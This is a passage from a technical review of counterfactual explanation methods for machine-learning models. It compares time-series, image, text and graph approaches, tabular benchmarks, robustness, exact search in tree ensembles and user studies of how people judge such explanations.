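| Coffee | 41% / 37% | 4% / 4% | 25% / 14% | 43% / 21% |
| Heartbeats | 28% / 26% | 22% / 2% | 50% / 16% | 44% / 13% |
| Hand movements | 23% / 20% | 19% / 23% | 18% / 11% | 57% / 30% |

Native Guide did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which Keane and colleagues attribute to its starting from a real series. The counterfactuals' absolute plausibility is much less clear, since the detectors flagged anywhere from none to half of them on the simulated signals. The comparison also leaves out the unchanged neighbours, which would have shown how often the detectors flag real series.

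The coffee model distinguishes Arabica from Robusta beans. One of the explanations makes sense to an expert because the copied stretch lies in the part of the spectrum that reflects caffeine content, which is lower in Arabica.

### Later methods for time series

Native Guide can change only one stretch, and only in series with a single channel, such as one sensor. Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, remove both restrictions. They still copy values from the nearest unlike neighbour, but a mask of zeros and ones decides separately for each moment whether to copy:

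x′ₜ = neighbour's value if mₜ = 1, and the query's own value if mₜ = 0

Native Guide corresponds to masks with a single run of ones. A series of 96 time steps has 4,656 such masks, but the total number of masks is 2⁹⁶, which is too many to try. Refoyo and Luengo therefore use a genetic algorithm to search for masks that give few changes, few separate stretches and a low autoencoder error. It returns a set of counterfactuals with different trade-offs between these aims. For series with several channels, the algorithm starts with one mask for all channels and later lets the masks differ.

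Replacing stretches of a series doesn't suit some signals. A worn bearing, for example, changes how a machine vibrates the whole time. *IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits both the query and its neighbour into components that add up to the original series, from the fastest oscillation to the slowest, plus a trend. It then replaces the query's components one at a time with the neighbour's until the outcome changes. It always keeps the query's own trend, so unlike Native Guide it can run out of components without changing the outcome.

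One study compared four methods on 50 test series from each of two datasets, one of machine faults and one of fruit-fly wing beats. Glacier is an optimiser that works on an autoencoder's compressed version of the series.

| Method | Valid (faults) | Distance (faults) | Valid (flies) | Distance (flies) | Moments changed (faults, flies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Guide | 100% | 20.8 | 100% | 0.87 | 59%, 55% |
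| IMFACT | 100% | 18.9 | 100% | 0.92 | 100%, 100% |
| Glacier | 100% | 8.8 | 36% | 3.55 | 100%, 100% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 58% | 14.8 | 30% | 1.07 | 100%, 100% |

After five years, Native Guide still performs well here. Only it and IMFACT always succeeded, and neither produced counterfactuals that were clearly closer to the query. IMFACT's main advantage is speed, at 0.4 seconds per fault series against 7.2 for Native Guide, although Schlegel and colleagues warn that the running times of the older methods varied widely between runs. Native Guide is designed to concentrate its changes in one region, which they call a plausibility problem. A more serious problem is that it had to copy more than half of each series on average, so its explanations are hardly local.

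Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, object to copied stretches because these can start and end abruptly, as in the vibration example. They use real series only to guide an optimiser, which minimises the usual terms for outcome, distance and sparsity plus the average DTW distance to the ten nearest series of the wanted class. Ordinary DTW has no usable slope where two pairings tie for best, so they replace it with a smoothed version.

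On eight datasets, at least 97.5% of the counterfactuals from Kostrzewa and colleagues' optimiser were valid. For M-CELS, which learns where to copy values from the neighbour, the share was below 50% on six of the eight. The optimiser's counterfactuals were also much closer to real series of the wanted class on all but one dataset, though it minimises nearly the same quantity used to measure that closeness. However, it made larger changes, with a total change of 9.9 on simulated signals, compared with 1.5 for M-CELS. Kostrzewa and colleagues did not test Native Guide, so their results don't show whether smoothing beats Native Guide's simpler copying.

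### Swapping regions of pictures

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) ask which parts of an image would have to look like parts of a second image for the model to predict a different class. The second image is a real one that the model already assigns to the desired class. It can be chosen at random or, for birds, by finding the image with the most similar pose.

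The method doesn't paste pixels. It cuts the network in two after its convolutional layers. The first half, f, turns a picture into a grid of cells, each of which is a list of numbers describing one area. The second half, g, turns the grid into a prediction. The counterfactual is a mixed grid:

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here I is the query and I′ is the other picture. The matrix P rearranges the cells of I′, so that a beak in one corner can replace a beak in another. The vector a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies each cell by the matching vector entry. The aim is to replace as few cells as possible.

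Trying every combination would take too long, so the search is greedy. It tries each cell of I′ in each position of I, keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the wanted class, and repeats until the prediction changes. A grid of 7 × 7 cells requires 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials for the first swap. A faster version replaces the zeros and ones with fractions and uses gradients to adjust them. It found the same best swap in 80% of cases.

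| Images | Average swaps needed | Cells in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.67 | 16 |
| Sanskrit characters | 1.46 | 16 |
| Birds, similar species | 5.3 | 49 |
| Birds, random species | 7.4 | 49 |

With different pictures of the same wanted species, the first swap still affected the same cell of the query 78% of the time. Almost all the swapped cells (97%) lay on the bird rather than the background.

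But the two cells showed the same part of the bird only 20% of the time. In one example, the long legs of one bird replaced the head of another. The search can produce such a mixture because it doesn't require the result to be a possible bird. The composite pictures in the paper are only illustrations. The prediction changes for the mixed grid, but the network might give a different prediction for the pasted picture.

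### Matching parts by meaning

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a second network whose only job is to judge whether two cells show the same kind of thing. It provides an embedding, a list of numbers for each cell, such that cells with similar content get similar lists. The search then maximises

log(probability of the wanted class) + λ · log(probability that the two cells match)

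The program also takes cells from several images of the target class instead of one. To save time, it runs the classifier only on the 10% of cell pairs that match best.

Tests on the same bird dataset show what each change contributes:

| Version | Same part in both cells | Swaps needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
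| With several pictures | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both, and only the best-matching pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The baseline is lower than Goyal and colleagues' own 20% partly because Vandenhende and colleagues chose the species and pictures differently. Matching alone makes the explanation longer, since it rules out some of the most effective swaps, but a larger supply of real parts more than makes up for this. About two thirds of the swaps still pair different parts. On photographs of dogs, the full method matched parts only 16% of the time and needed slightly more swaps than the original method.

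The choice of embedding was crucial. When cells were matched using the bird classifier's own features, the two cells showed the same part 10.1% of the time. With features from a network trained on unlabelled pictures, this rose to 22.0%, almost the same as with a detector trained on labelled bird parts (22.2%). The classifier has learned to tell one species' beak from another's, so it places their beaks far apart, but the search needs them close together. Yadav and Chaudhuri found that a classifier's last layer gives the neighbours most likely to share its predicted label, but that layer is poorly suited to finding matching parts in pictures that the classifier treats differently.

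Image generators can also keep the change local. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) let a generative model redraw only a region chosen in advance, which the user can mark. The new content fits its surroundings, but it no longer comes from a particular photograph.

### Retrieving a text

The text methods mentioned earlier edit the input rather than retrieve documents. SEDC deletes words, and Polyjuice uses a language model to rewrite the sentence. Retrieval would return a text that somebody wrote, but it may differ from the query in too many words to show the reason for the label. Suppose a model labels the review "The film was dull from start to finish" as negative. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" changes one word and makes the reason obvious. The nearest real positive review might be "A clever thriller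 with a superb cast", which has hardly a word in common with the query.

Counting shared words is a poor way to match texts, because two reviews can share most of their words but have opposite meanings if only one contains a "not". For a negative review, a search using embeddings of whole texts could instead find a positive review of the same film, or one that discusses the same aspects. The reader would still have to work out which of the many differences changed the label. A retrieved text is therefore more useful as an example of the other class, or as a source of phrases to copy, than as a minimal change.

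### Retrieving a graph

A graph can represent a molecule, a social network or a brain. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the counterfactual happens to be an existing drug. A model predicts that the antibiotic cephalexin won't treat an infection, and the structural change that would reverse the prediction produces amoxicillin.

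Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, measured how far real and constructed counterfactuals lie from the query. Their nodes are brain regions, and an edge joins two regions whose activity rises and falls together. A classifier predicts whether the brain belongs to a person with autism. Since every brain has the same regions, the distance is simply the number of edges that appear in one graph but not in the other:

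d(E, E′) = |E \ E′| + |E′ \ E|

Molecules are harder to compare, because one carbon atom looks like another and a program must first decide which atoms correspond.

Their baseline, Dataset Search, returns the closest real brain network whose recorded and predicted classes both differ from the query's prediction, the same filter that NICE uses. Their own method constructs a graph in two phases. It first adds and removes random edges, five at a time, until the prediction changes, then undoes as many of these changes as it can while keeping the new prediction. A second version uses a dataset to favour edges that are common in one class and rare in the other. Its final counterfactuals were about as close to the query, but it needed fewer runs of the classifier.

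In the autism data, the nearest real brain graph that could serve as a counterfactual differed from the query in about 1,000 edges on average, too many to read one by one. The constructed graphs typically differed in between 4 and 134 edges, depending on the classifier. With 116 regions there are 6,670 possible edges, and Abrate and Bonchi kept roughly the strongest tenth. Two random graphs of that density would differ in about 1,200 edges, so the nearest real counterfactual is only slightly more similar to the query than a random graph would be.

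Abrate and Bonchi conclude that the constructed graphs are much better, but they judge quality by distance alone. They assume that a graph close to a real one must be realistic, and adversarial examples show that this assumption is false for images. If brain region A's activity closely follows B's and B's closely follows C's, A's will usually follow C's too, and flipping single edges doesn't account for this. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (2023) instead changes whole triangles or larger groups of fully connected regions. These changes are meant to make the explanation easier to understand, but they may also preserve more of the brain's structure.

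A learned embedding could select a real brain that is more similar to the query according to the classifier. It could not shorten the explanation, because Dataset Search already returns the suitable brain that differs from the query in the fewest edges.

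## Measured against methods that optimise over the input space

Many of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Three benchmarks from 2021 and 2022 compare larger groups of methods, most of which can choose any values in the input space. No method leads on every measure in any of the three. Their findings on plausibility are less consistent, mainly because they measure it differently.

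### Three benchmarks

Guidotti used four tabular datasets about people, with 1,000 to 32,561 records each. He trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset and explained 100 test cases per model, varying how many counterfactuals he requested. One group of explainers was five optimisers and a brute-force search from existing libraries, plus his own version of Keane and Smyth's method. He programmed a second group himself, including NNCE, a tree method, growing spheres and a program that changes values at random.

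In the first group, only DiCE, brute force and Keane and Smyth's method delivered at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested. The other optimisers often returned nothing. Wachter and colleagues' optimiser and the prototype-guided one stayed closest to the query. Keane and Smyth's method and DiCE gave the most varied counterfactuals. Apart from brute force, only Keane and Smyth's method produced a notable share of actionable ones, but it was also the least consistent between similar queries.

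Guidotti concludes that methods using real cases or values offer the best trade-off between similarity, diversity and plausibility, without outstanding results on any one property. He suggests trying them first. The evidence is narrow, though. Keane and Smyth's method was the only one of its kind in the first group, and Guidotti evidently ran it without the limit of two differences. For one refused applicant in the German credit data, its three counterfactuals changed five, three and seven features. (For the same applicant, three other methods found that he would have got the loan if he had not had a telephone.)

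The running times depend more on the implementations than on the methods. Guidotti's nearest-neighbour search took over 20 seconds on average, while the NICE benchmark recorded a few milliseconds for the same kind of search.

In *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) compared ten algorithms on 22 datasets. They explained 3,925 predictions of small neural networks and evaluated the algorithms on nine measures: coverage, sparsity, three distances, stability, running time and two checks of realism. None of the ten algorithms returns a stored neighbour or copies from one, so the study measures only the performance of alternatives to instance-based methods.

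CADEX, a gradient-based optimiser, had the best coverage at 90%. Growing Spheres found much closer counterfactuals, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.75, compared with 4.3 for CADEX. Mazzine and Martens then counted only realistic counterfactuals, which had to keep numerical values within the recorded range, assign exactly one category to each categorical feature, and satisfy a few known relationships, such as area = π × radius². CADEX's coverage fell to 66%, and no other algorithm exceeded 33%. On datasets that mix numbers and categories, the second-best algorithm reached 11%.

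An unchanged stored neighbour would pass these checks unless the data contain errors, because recorded cases already satisfy the rules. A NICE hybrid would pass the first two but could fail the third if it copied a radius without the matching area.

The third benchmark, *CARLA*, does include a method that returns stored cases, called FACE. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues tested two versions of it and nine other methods on three datasets. The table shows some of their results for a neural network that predicts income. The second column gives the share of the counterfactual's five nearest records that the model puts in the wanted class. "Unnecessary changes" are those that could be undone, one at a time, without losing the wanted outcome. CLUE uses a generative model to look for inputs the classifier is confident about.

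| Method | Neighbours in wanted class | Unnecessary changes | Forbidden changes | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE, distance limit | 65% | 5.19 | 1.45 | 4.36 |
| FACE, k neighbours | 60% | 5.11 | 1.41 | 4.31 |
| CLUE | 82% | 8.05 | 1.28 | 2.70 |
| DiCE | 71% | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | 30% | 3.77 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues name the distance-limit version of FACE the strongest on the first measure among methods that allow for dependence between features, but CLUE and DiCE both scored higher in this test. On a credit dataset, FACE reached 98–99%, while three methods built on generative models reached 100%.

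FACE's answers also contained many unnecessary changes, which is expected because it returns whole records. More worryingly, they made an average of 1.45 changes to age, sex and race, which were supposed to stay fixed. Age can account for at most one change per answer, which means that many answers also changed sex or race.

Across the benchmarks, optimisers sometimes failed to find a counterfactual. Even in the CARLA tests, where most methods nearly always succeeded, Wachter and colleagues' optimiser found one for only half of the queries to the income network. The plausibility of that optimiser's counterfactuals differed sharply between benchmarks. They were among the most plausible in Guidotti's tests, but in the CARLA test on income only 23% of the records around them were in the wanted class.

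### Plausibility scores that reward the wrong thing

Guidotti's score is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest known record, whatever that record's outcome. This favours small changes, because for any ordinary distance

distance from x′ to the data ≤ d(x, x′) + distance from x to the data

If the query is close to the data and the optimiser barely moves it, the counterfactual will also be close to the data, even if it is an adversarial example. The CARLA measure is stricter because it also requires the neighbours to be in the wanted class. Guidotti's tests may also overstate how well the optimisers performed, because an average over successful answers leaves out the queries for which they found no counterfactual.

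For methods that return stored cases, Guidotti's score is circular, since an unchanged record always gets a perfect 0. The CARLA measure has a milder version of this problem because a stored case is its own nearest record. Unless the program excludes the case itself, one of its five neighbours is certain to be in the wanted class.

One remedy is to split the records in half, let the method search one half, and then measure distances from its counterfactuals to the other half. A typical stored case then gets an ordinary score, while one containing a typing error gets a poor score. Another remedy, which Guidotti also suggests, is to use an outlier detector.

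In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) used an isolation forest, which flags cases that random splits can quickly separate from the rest. They set it to reject 10% of the training data, so a randomly chosen training record would pass 90% of the time. Of the closest possible counterfactuals for random forests, between 18% and 96% passed, depending on the dataset. Nearest unlike neighbours might pass less often than random records, since they tend to lie near a boundary, but on some datasets the pass rate for the closest possible counterfactuals is very far below 90%. This comparison is better evidence for the plausibility of stored cases than a score of 0. Only user studies can show whether any of these scores matches what people find plausible.

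### What to divide the distance by

A distance of 0.4 can be short in one dataset and long in another, so researchers often divide distances by a reference distance. Keane and Smyth's relative distance divides by the distance between a native pair, so it helps check whether adaptation enlarges the differences it copies.

Dividing a counterfactual's distance from the query by the distance between the pair of cases it was adapted from is less useful for comparing methods. A pair whose members are far apart can make a distant counterfactual seem close, and methods that use no pairs have no denominator. Delaney and colleagues instead divided by the distance from the query to its nearest unlike neighbour, which shows how much closer adaptation gets than plain retrieval. If an exact method can find the closest possible counterfactual, the distance to that counterfactual is an even better denominator.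 *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) reports this last ratio.

The table gives all three for the toy loan, with case D in the files. The smallest possible distance is 0.25.

| Applicant in the explanation (income, debt, years) | Distance | Divided by the pair's distance | Divided by the nearest unlike neighbour's | Divided by the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 6, 4 (case A) | 0.60 | – | 1.00 | 2.4 |
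| 80, 10, 2 (from the pair B and C) | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| 40, 10, 4 (from the pair D and A) | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.6 |

Only the pair measure prefers the applicant who earns £80,000.

### When the model changes

A person may need months to act on a counterfactual, and by then the lender may have a new model. A 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, distinguishes four kinds of robustness:

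- The counterfactual remains valid after small changes to the model, such as retraining on slightly different data.
- It is also valid for other models that are about equally accurate.
- It remains valid if the person carries out the change imprecisely.
- Similar people get similar counterfactuals.

Of the 35 methods in the survey, 18 address the first kind and only three the second. The usual measure for the first is the share of counterfactuals that are still valid after retraining.

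Jiang and colleagues credit Pawelczyk and others with showing in 2020 that counterfactuals in dense regions of the data are more likely to be valid for another model than the closest counterfactuals are. This is likely because accurate models have to agree where there are many training cases but can differ in empty regions. Counterfactuals in dense regions require a larger change to the input. In experiments, they remained valid for another model more often, but the rate was still far below 100%.

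Stored neighbours also tend to lie further past the boundary, which is a separate advantage from density. This margin helps even if the model stays the same. The toy optimiser's applicant has exactly 5.5 points, so someone who applies a month early gets 5.4 and is refused. Case A has 6.8 points and would still get the loan with a year less in the job. An optimiser can build in the same margin by aiming for a higher score, and for linear models that is enough to protect against some kinds of change. It may not be enough for complex models, so several methods also require high scores at points near the counterfactual.

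A program can also filter stored cases for robustness, as RNCE does. Such precautions don't necessarily move the counterfactual further from the input. Jiang and colleagues report that in one study, several robust methods often found closer counterfactuals than methods that ignored robustness.

For the fourth kind of robustness, the evidence on stored cases seems contradictory. Theory for linear models suggests that plausible counterfactuals vary less between similar queries, but Keane and Smyth's method was the least stable in Guidotti's tests. His formula may explain part of this. For a query x and its nearest record x̄ with the same outcome, it is

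instability = average distance between members of the two answer sets / (1 + d(x, x̄))

The average covers all pairs of answers, so a varied set looks unstable even when both people get the same answers. Suppose the toy lender tells two identical applicants that either 4.5 years in the job or an income of £55,000 would have been enough. These two answers are 0.75 apart, so the instability is (0 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.375 instead of 0. Keane and Smyth's method was among the most diverse in the benchmark, so it would score badly even if its answers were stable. Matching each answer to its closest counterpart in the other set would avoid the problem.

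### Exact search in tree ensembles

Speed used to be a strong argument for using stored neighbours, because exact methods had to solve a large optimisation problem for every query. Two 2026 papers weaken this argument for random forests and boosted trees, which are among the most common models for tabular data.

Both methods rely on the fact that a tree ensemble's prediction can change only when a feature crosses a value at which some tree splits. If the trees split income only at £35,000 and £50,000, an applicant gets the same prediction with an income of £36,000 as with £49,000, provided nothing else changes. The method in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* chooses an interval for each feature instead of an exact value. These intervals determine which leaf the applicant reaches in each tree, and so the ensemble's prediction. A constraint solver discards combinations of intervals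 that can't give the wanted outcome or can't be closer than the best counterfactual found so far, until it has proved that no closer one exists.

On random forests that average the scores of 100 trees of depth 5, the new method's median time per query ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 62 seconds for OCEAN, an earlier exact method. Requiring every counterfactual to pass the isolation forest's plausibility check raised the new method's time to between 9 and 43 seconds. The resulting counterfactuals are provably the closest that pass the check.

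*Counterfactual Maps* moves most of the work to a stage before the first query:

1. Divide the input space into boxes within which the ensemble always makes the same prediction.
2. Store the boxes of each class in a search tree, similar to the k-d tree for stored cases.
3. For a query, find the nearest box of the wanted class, skipping branches that can't contain a closer one.
4. Return the point in that box closest to the query.

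On five datasets, preparation took between 0.2 seconds and nine minutes. Each query then took 1 to 45 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 to 43 seconds for OCEAN, which returns equally close counterfactuals. Stored neighbours therefore have only a small speed advantage for models of this size. However, the datasets had at most 23 features and 10,459 records, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the ensemble.

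Khouna and colleagues also tested LIRE, which searches only the boxes that contain training cases. It always found a valid counterfactual, but on average these were 1.1 to 3.4 times as far away as necessary, depending on the dataset. On the same data, the nearest unlike neighbour must be at least as far away as LIRE's answer, because every stored case with the wanted prediction lies in one of LIRE's boxes, and the nearest point of a box can't be further away than a case inside it.

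### Where exact search remains out of reach

These results don't extend to every model. Artelt and colleagues prove that even a roughly optimal counterfactual can be hard to find when features are binary. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model, p is any polynomial, and the loss is a version of Wachter and colleagues' in which λ weights the size of the change. This holds for tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour models and neural networks with a single hidden layer.

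The proofs translate a logic puzzle into a model, so that finding an input with the wanted outcome amounts to solving the puzzle. If λ gives the size of the change very little weight, an input with the wanted outcome has a tiny loss and every other input has a large one. An algorithm that guaranteed a loss within even an enormous factor of the minimum would therefore have to find an input with the wanted outcome whenever one exists.

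Search can be fast in practice even when the problem is hard in the worst case, as with tree ensembles. The hardness theorems also don't cover continuous features, for which there are few results of any kind. The closest counterfactual for a single linear unit is easy to compute, but the problem becomes NP-complete if a neural network must also classify the answer as plausible. Artelt and colleagues suggest that, in many applications, it is better to accept a counterfactual with reasonable properties than to insist on the closest one.

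A stored case is already an input with a known outcome, so using one avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is finding an input that produces the desired outcome. This makes stored cases a sensible choice for a large neural network, or for a model that a lender can run but not inspect.

Searching stored cases is also convenient when a counterfactual has to be valid for several models. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that finding such a counterfactual for a set of piecewise linear models is NP-complete. With stored cases, the lender can run every record through all the models and return the nearest one that every model classifies as approved, if there is one. If the model changes every day, rerunning it on each record may be quicker than rebuilding a map.

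For a tree ensemble of moderate size that changes rarely, exact search is usually better for advice. If an applicant only needs two and a half more years in her job, the lender should tell her that rather than list three changes. The lender should add a safety margin, because the closest point of a box lies on its edge. It could still show case A beside the advice as an example of someone the model approves.

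### Pooling several methods

A lender can use more than one method. In *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023) combine several simple explainers, roughly as a random forest combines trees. Each explainer gets a random sample of the records and of the features the person can change. The program collects all the counterfactuals and selects at most k.

The three kinds of explainer in the pool use stored data to different degrees. The brute-force explainer uses records with a different outcome to divide each feature into bins, then tries the centre of each bin. It moves any successful candidate back towards the query as long as the candidate keeps the different outcome. The tree explainer starts from a stored case and restores the features that the person can't change. The third explainer, a version of growing spheres, generates its own points.

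The selection looks for the set S, from the pool C, that maximises

number of pool members in the neighbourhoods of S − λ · Σ d(c, x), summed over c in S

A counterfactual's neighbourhood is the h members of the pool most similar to it. Two counterfactuals from different parts of the pool cover more neighbours, while the second term penalises distance from the query.

Suppose the pool for the toy loan contains four counterfactuals: 4.5 years in the job, 4.6 years in the job, an income of 55 and an income of 56. Suppose also that each neighbourhood consists of a counterfactual and the one nearest to it. With k = 2 and λ = 1, the two closest counterfactuals, 4.5 and 4.6 years, score 2 − 0.51 = 1.49. The pair of 4.5 years and an income of 55 covers all four counterfactuals and scores 4 − 0.75 = 3.25, so the program selects it. With λ = 5, distance matters more and the best choice is 4.5 years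 alone.

Guidotti and Ruggieri expect the combination to be more stable than its parts, just as averaging makes a forest of decision trees more stable than a single tree. Random sampling reduces this stability, because two runs can fill the pool with different candidates unless the program fixes the random seed.

Stępka and colleagues' approach discards any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every criterion, so its users need to choose the criteria carefully. If the criteria include distance to the query and distance to the nearest record, a stored case scores 0 on the second. Only another stored case can match that score, and no stored counterfactual is closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour. The filter therefore cannot remove that neighbour unless another stored counterfactual is equally close, even if the record is unusual or the advice is poor.

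## What user studies show

All of these benchmarks score counterfactuals without showing them to anyone. User evaluations were also rare among the 100 counterfactual methods that Keane and others surveyed in 2021. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports that only 21% of the surveyed papers included a user evaluation, and only 7% used one to compare different methods. Many of the other user evaluations compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation.

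It is unclear whether these shares have risen. That paper and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) both list newer experiments but still cite the 2021 figures. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies across the whole field, still finds evaluation too technical and not focused enough on users.

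Some user studies ask people to rate explanations, while others test whether people who have seen explanations can predict the model's outputs or make better choices. A method can do well in one kind of study but not in the other.

### Similar cases and unlike neighbours

Researchers in case-based reasoning ran some of the earliest user studies. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) explained predictions of blood-alcohol levels with either a similar case or a rule. The case-based explanations scored significantly better.

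Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, point out that a similar case is not always enough to explain a prediction, because the reader may not see why the case is relevant. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, added text about the features and an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. In a preliminary test, warnings about uncertain predictions lowered people's confidence in the system.

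In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested the nearest unlike neighbour directly. Their 89 participants, mostly young and well educated, each read 12 descriptions of visits to a pub. For each visit, a case-based system predicted whether the drinker was over the legal limit and showed the most similar case from its records. The explanation had four versions. The system showed this case alone, with a table of the similarities, with a text about the similarities, or with the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the nearest case with the opposite outcome. Participants saw each version three times and rated it from 1 to 5.

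The version with the unlike neighbour got the lowest ratings. The table shows how many points higher the other versions scored, after adjusting for the similarity of the cases and for wrong predictions.

| Similar case shown with | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| a table of similarities | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| a text about similarities | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

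All nine differences were statistically significant but small. The type of explanation accounted for only 5–7% of the variation in ratings, and people rated every version positively on average. Without the adjustment, the difference in goodness between the similar case alone and the version with the unlike neighbour was not significant.

Gates and colleagues had expected the second case to help people judge how far the first one applied. They suggest that experts in a harder field might make more use of it. A simpler explanation is that an unlike neighbour works like the warnings in the 2005 study. If the system predicts that a man is over the limit and then shows a similar man who was under it, the reader has a reason to doubt the prediction.

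Participants had reason to doubt the predictions, because about half of the 12 were wrong and they weren't told which. A good explanation would lower trust in the wrong predictions without changing trust in the right ones, but Gates and colleagues don't report whether the unlike neighbour did this. They cite a 2006 study by Doyle and others in which unlike neighbours had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

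Neither study provides much evidence about the refused loan applicant, because the participants were deciding whether to believe a prediction about a stranger. The applicant already knows that the lender refused her and wants to know what would have changed the decision.

### How many changes people like

The reported preference for two or three changes comes from *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), in which 164 people evaluated explanations from several methods. But Förster, Klier and colleagues call concreteness, coherence and relevance the decisive qualities.

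A later experiment deliberately varied the number of features. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues showed 280 people explanations of credit decisions with one, two or three features. Participants judged the explanation detailed enough in about 35% of answers for one feature, 50% for two and 60% for three. Explanations with two features were the easiest to understand, slightly ahead of those with three.

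However, these figures combine three kinds of explanation: plain lists of reasons, counterfactuals, and counterfactuals with an added "even if" clause. With more features, the lists became easier to understand and the "even if" versions became harder, while ordinary counterfactuals got similar ratings. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer two changes to three, and did not test longer explanations.

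### Whether real cases look realistic

Förster, Hühn and colleagues tested longer counterfactuals for house prices in *Capturing Users' Reality*. They built an optimiser that favours dense regions of the data and compared it with a version of Wachter and colleagues' optimiser. The counterfactuals from their new optimiser changed a median of six features, compared with three for the Wachter version. In the first part of the study, 46 students rated descriptions of houses near their university on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing where each description came from.

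| Source of the description | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Density-guided optimiser | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Wachter-style optimiser | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real houses from the dataset | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Each value drawn at random from the dataset | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The last two rows matter most for instance-based methods. Real houses did not look significantly more realistic or typical than those generated by the density-guided optimiser, so readers may not notice the main advantage of a native counterfactual. The houses in the last row are endogenous, but they still looked the least realistic. A NICE hybrid mixes only two records and would probably do better, but the study tested none.

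In the second part, the students saw an original house beside its counterfactual. They tended to notice the extra changes in the density-guided counterfactuals, but still tended to find them better at explaining the difference in price. Each tendency appeared in 63% of the pairs and was only weakly significant (p < 0.1).

### Computed scores against people's ratings

If sparsity, proximity and closeness to the data matter to people, computed measures of these properties should predict people's ratings. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested this with 167 people and 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings on qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction. The researchers compared the average ratings with seven computed measures, including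 the number of changes, the distance from the query and the distance to the five nearest training records.

The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets. Combining several measures did not reliably improve the predictions. Similarly, a 2024 study by Tominaga and others, cited in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that counterfactuals optimised for proximity and sparsity often failed to match users' preferences.

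The 2026 result has limits. All 85 counterfactuals came from prototype-guided optimisation, and their average ratings varied little (a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale), which left little for any measure to predict. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The result is good evidence that computed scores can't replace asking people, but the scores may still correlate with what people like more weakly than the study could detect.

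People's ratings are also less precise than their labels suggest. In the same study, one underlying factor explained 74% of the variation across the five qualities, so a rating of "plausible" may mostly mean that the person liked the explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings of this kind to predict overall satisfaction. In that study, 206 people judged 30 scenarios on feasibility, trust, fairness and other qualities. The predictions help describe what satisfied people have in mind, but a developer still has to collect the ratings from people.

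### Learning from the closest counterfactual

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) measured learning instead. In their online game, players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A hidden decision tree determines how much the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, the game shows choices that would have given a better result.

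One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw native ones, which had to come from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues call the native ones "plausible" and expected them to help more, because they would give players a better picture of the data.

Instead, among the 74 players whose data passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end, by 0.7 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.1 in round 12. Averaged over all 12 rounds, the difference was not significant. The two groups were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered and found the explanations equally useful, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

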